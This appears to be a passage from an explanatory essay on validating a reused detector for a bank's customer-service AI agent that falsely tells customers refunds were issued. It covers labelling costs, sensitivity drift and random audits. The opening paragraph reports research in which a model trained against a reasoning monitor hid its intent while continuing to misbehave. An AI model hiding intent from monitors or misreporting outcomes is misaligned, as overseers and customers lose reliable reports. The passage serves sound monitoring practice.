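The last change is the most serious because it gives the agent an incentive to evade the detector. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using one language model to monitor the written reasoning of another. When the researchers penalised the reasoning that the monitor flagged, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the monitored model hid its intent. The monitor had worked before this training, but afterwards it would have shown an improvement that was mostly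 false. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI now leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor flags its behaviour.

The bank could cause a milder form of this problem without training anything. If its engineers try ten versions of the agent's instructions and keep the one with the fewest alarms, they may select the version whose false claims the classifier is worst at recognising. They should use payment records to choose between the versions, or label a sample from the chosen version before relying on its alarm rate.

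Small losses can also accumulate. For example, the bank might accept any update to its classifier that lowers sensitivity by no more than three percentage points. Five updates that each lowered it by two points would all pass, and together they would reduce it from 71% to 61%. Lonkar proposes comparing each new version of an agent with a fixed earlier version as well as with the current one.

Some changes happen without anyone at the bank knowing, such as when customers learn a new way to phrase complaints. The bank should therefore keep labelling a few randomly chosen unflagged conversations. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a similar practice, and NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends on for review a random 5% of the activity that its first layer of probes doesn't flag. Labelling ten conversations a day would take the bank half an hour. At the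 current rate of missed claims, the bank would find about 15 a year this way. That is enough to notice a tenfold increase within a couple of weeks, but a doubling could go unnoticed for many months.

### Whether it would be cheaper to build a new detector

Even with validation, reusing the airline's detector would save the bank more than 350 hours of labelling compared with building one from scratch. Labelling the validation sample of 1,600 conversations takes 80 hours at three minutes each. To train a new classifier, the bank would have to collect 100 false claims. At a base rate of 1.4%, that means labelling about 7,100 random conversations, which takes 357 hours. The new classifier would then need its own test, which would take another 80 hours.

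Reusing the airline's classifier saves the bank less once the bank has tested it. The bank now has 107 labelled false claims, enough to train its own classifier, and would need only a new sample to test it. (The airline's classifier caught nearly all of these claims, so the new one might miss the same kinds of claims that the airline's does.) A prompted LLM judge needs no training labels, though the warning on hamel.dev about upkeep still applies. The engineer is therefore right that reuse saves much less than it seems to when someone first offers a free detector.

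Reused and new detectors both need local validation. Most of the cost comes from finding enough failures to measure how many the detector misses, and that cost is the same for both. How much validation the bank needs depends on what it wants to know. If it only wants to help its reviewers choose which cases to read, it can label a few hundred alarms to see whether they are worth reading, and make no claim about the failures the detector misses. If it wants to tell a regulator that the detector catches 95% of false refund claims, it has to pay for a sample large enough to measure the misses, whichever detector it uses.

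For very rare failures, neither option may be practical. If one conversation in 100,000 contains the failure, the bank would have to label 5.9 million random conversations to find 59 failures. It could test the detector on planted cases and report which kinds the detector catches, but it couldn't use those results to state a sensitivity for natural failures.

The bank should also ask whether it needs a detector at all. hamel.dev advises teams to fix obvious prompt problems first and to build automated evaluators only for failures that persist. The bank's engineers could make the agent copy a refund's status directly from the approval system instead of describing it in its own words. This change might remove most of the false claims in a few days of work, and the engineers could check whether it did against the payment records they would have used to validate the classifier.
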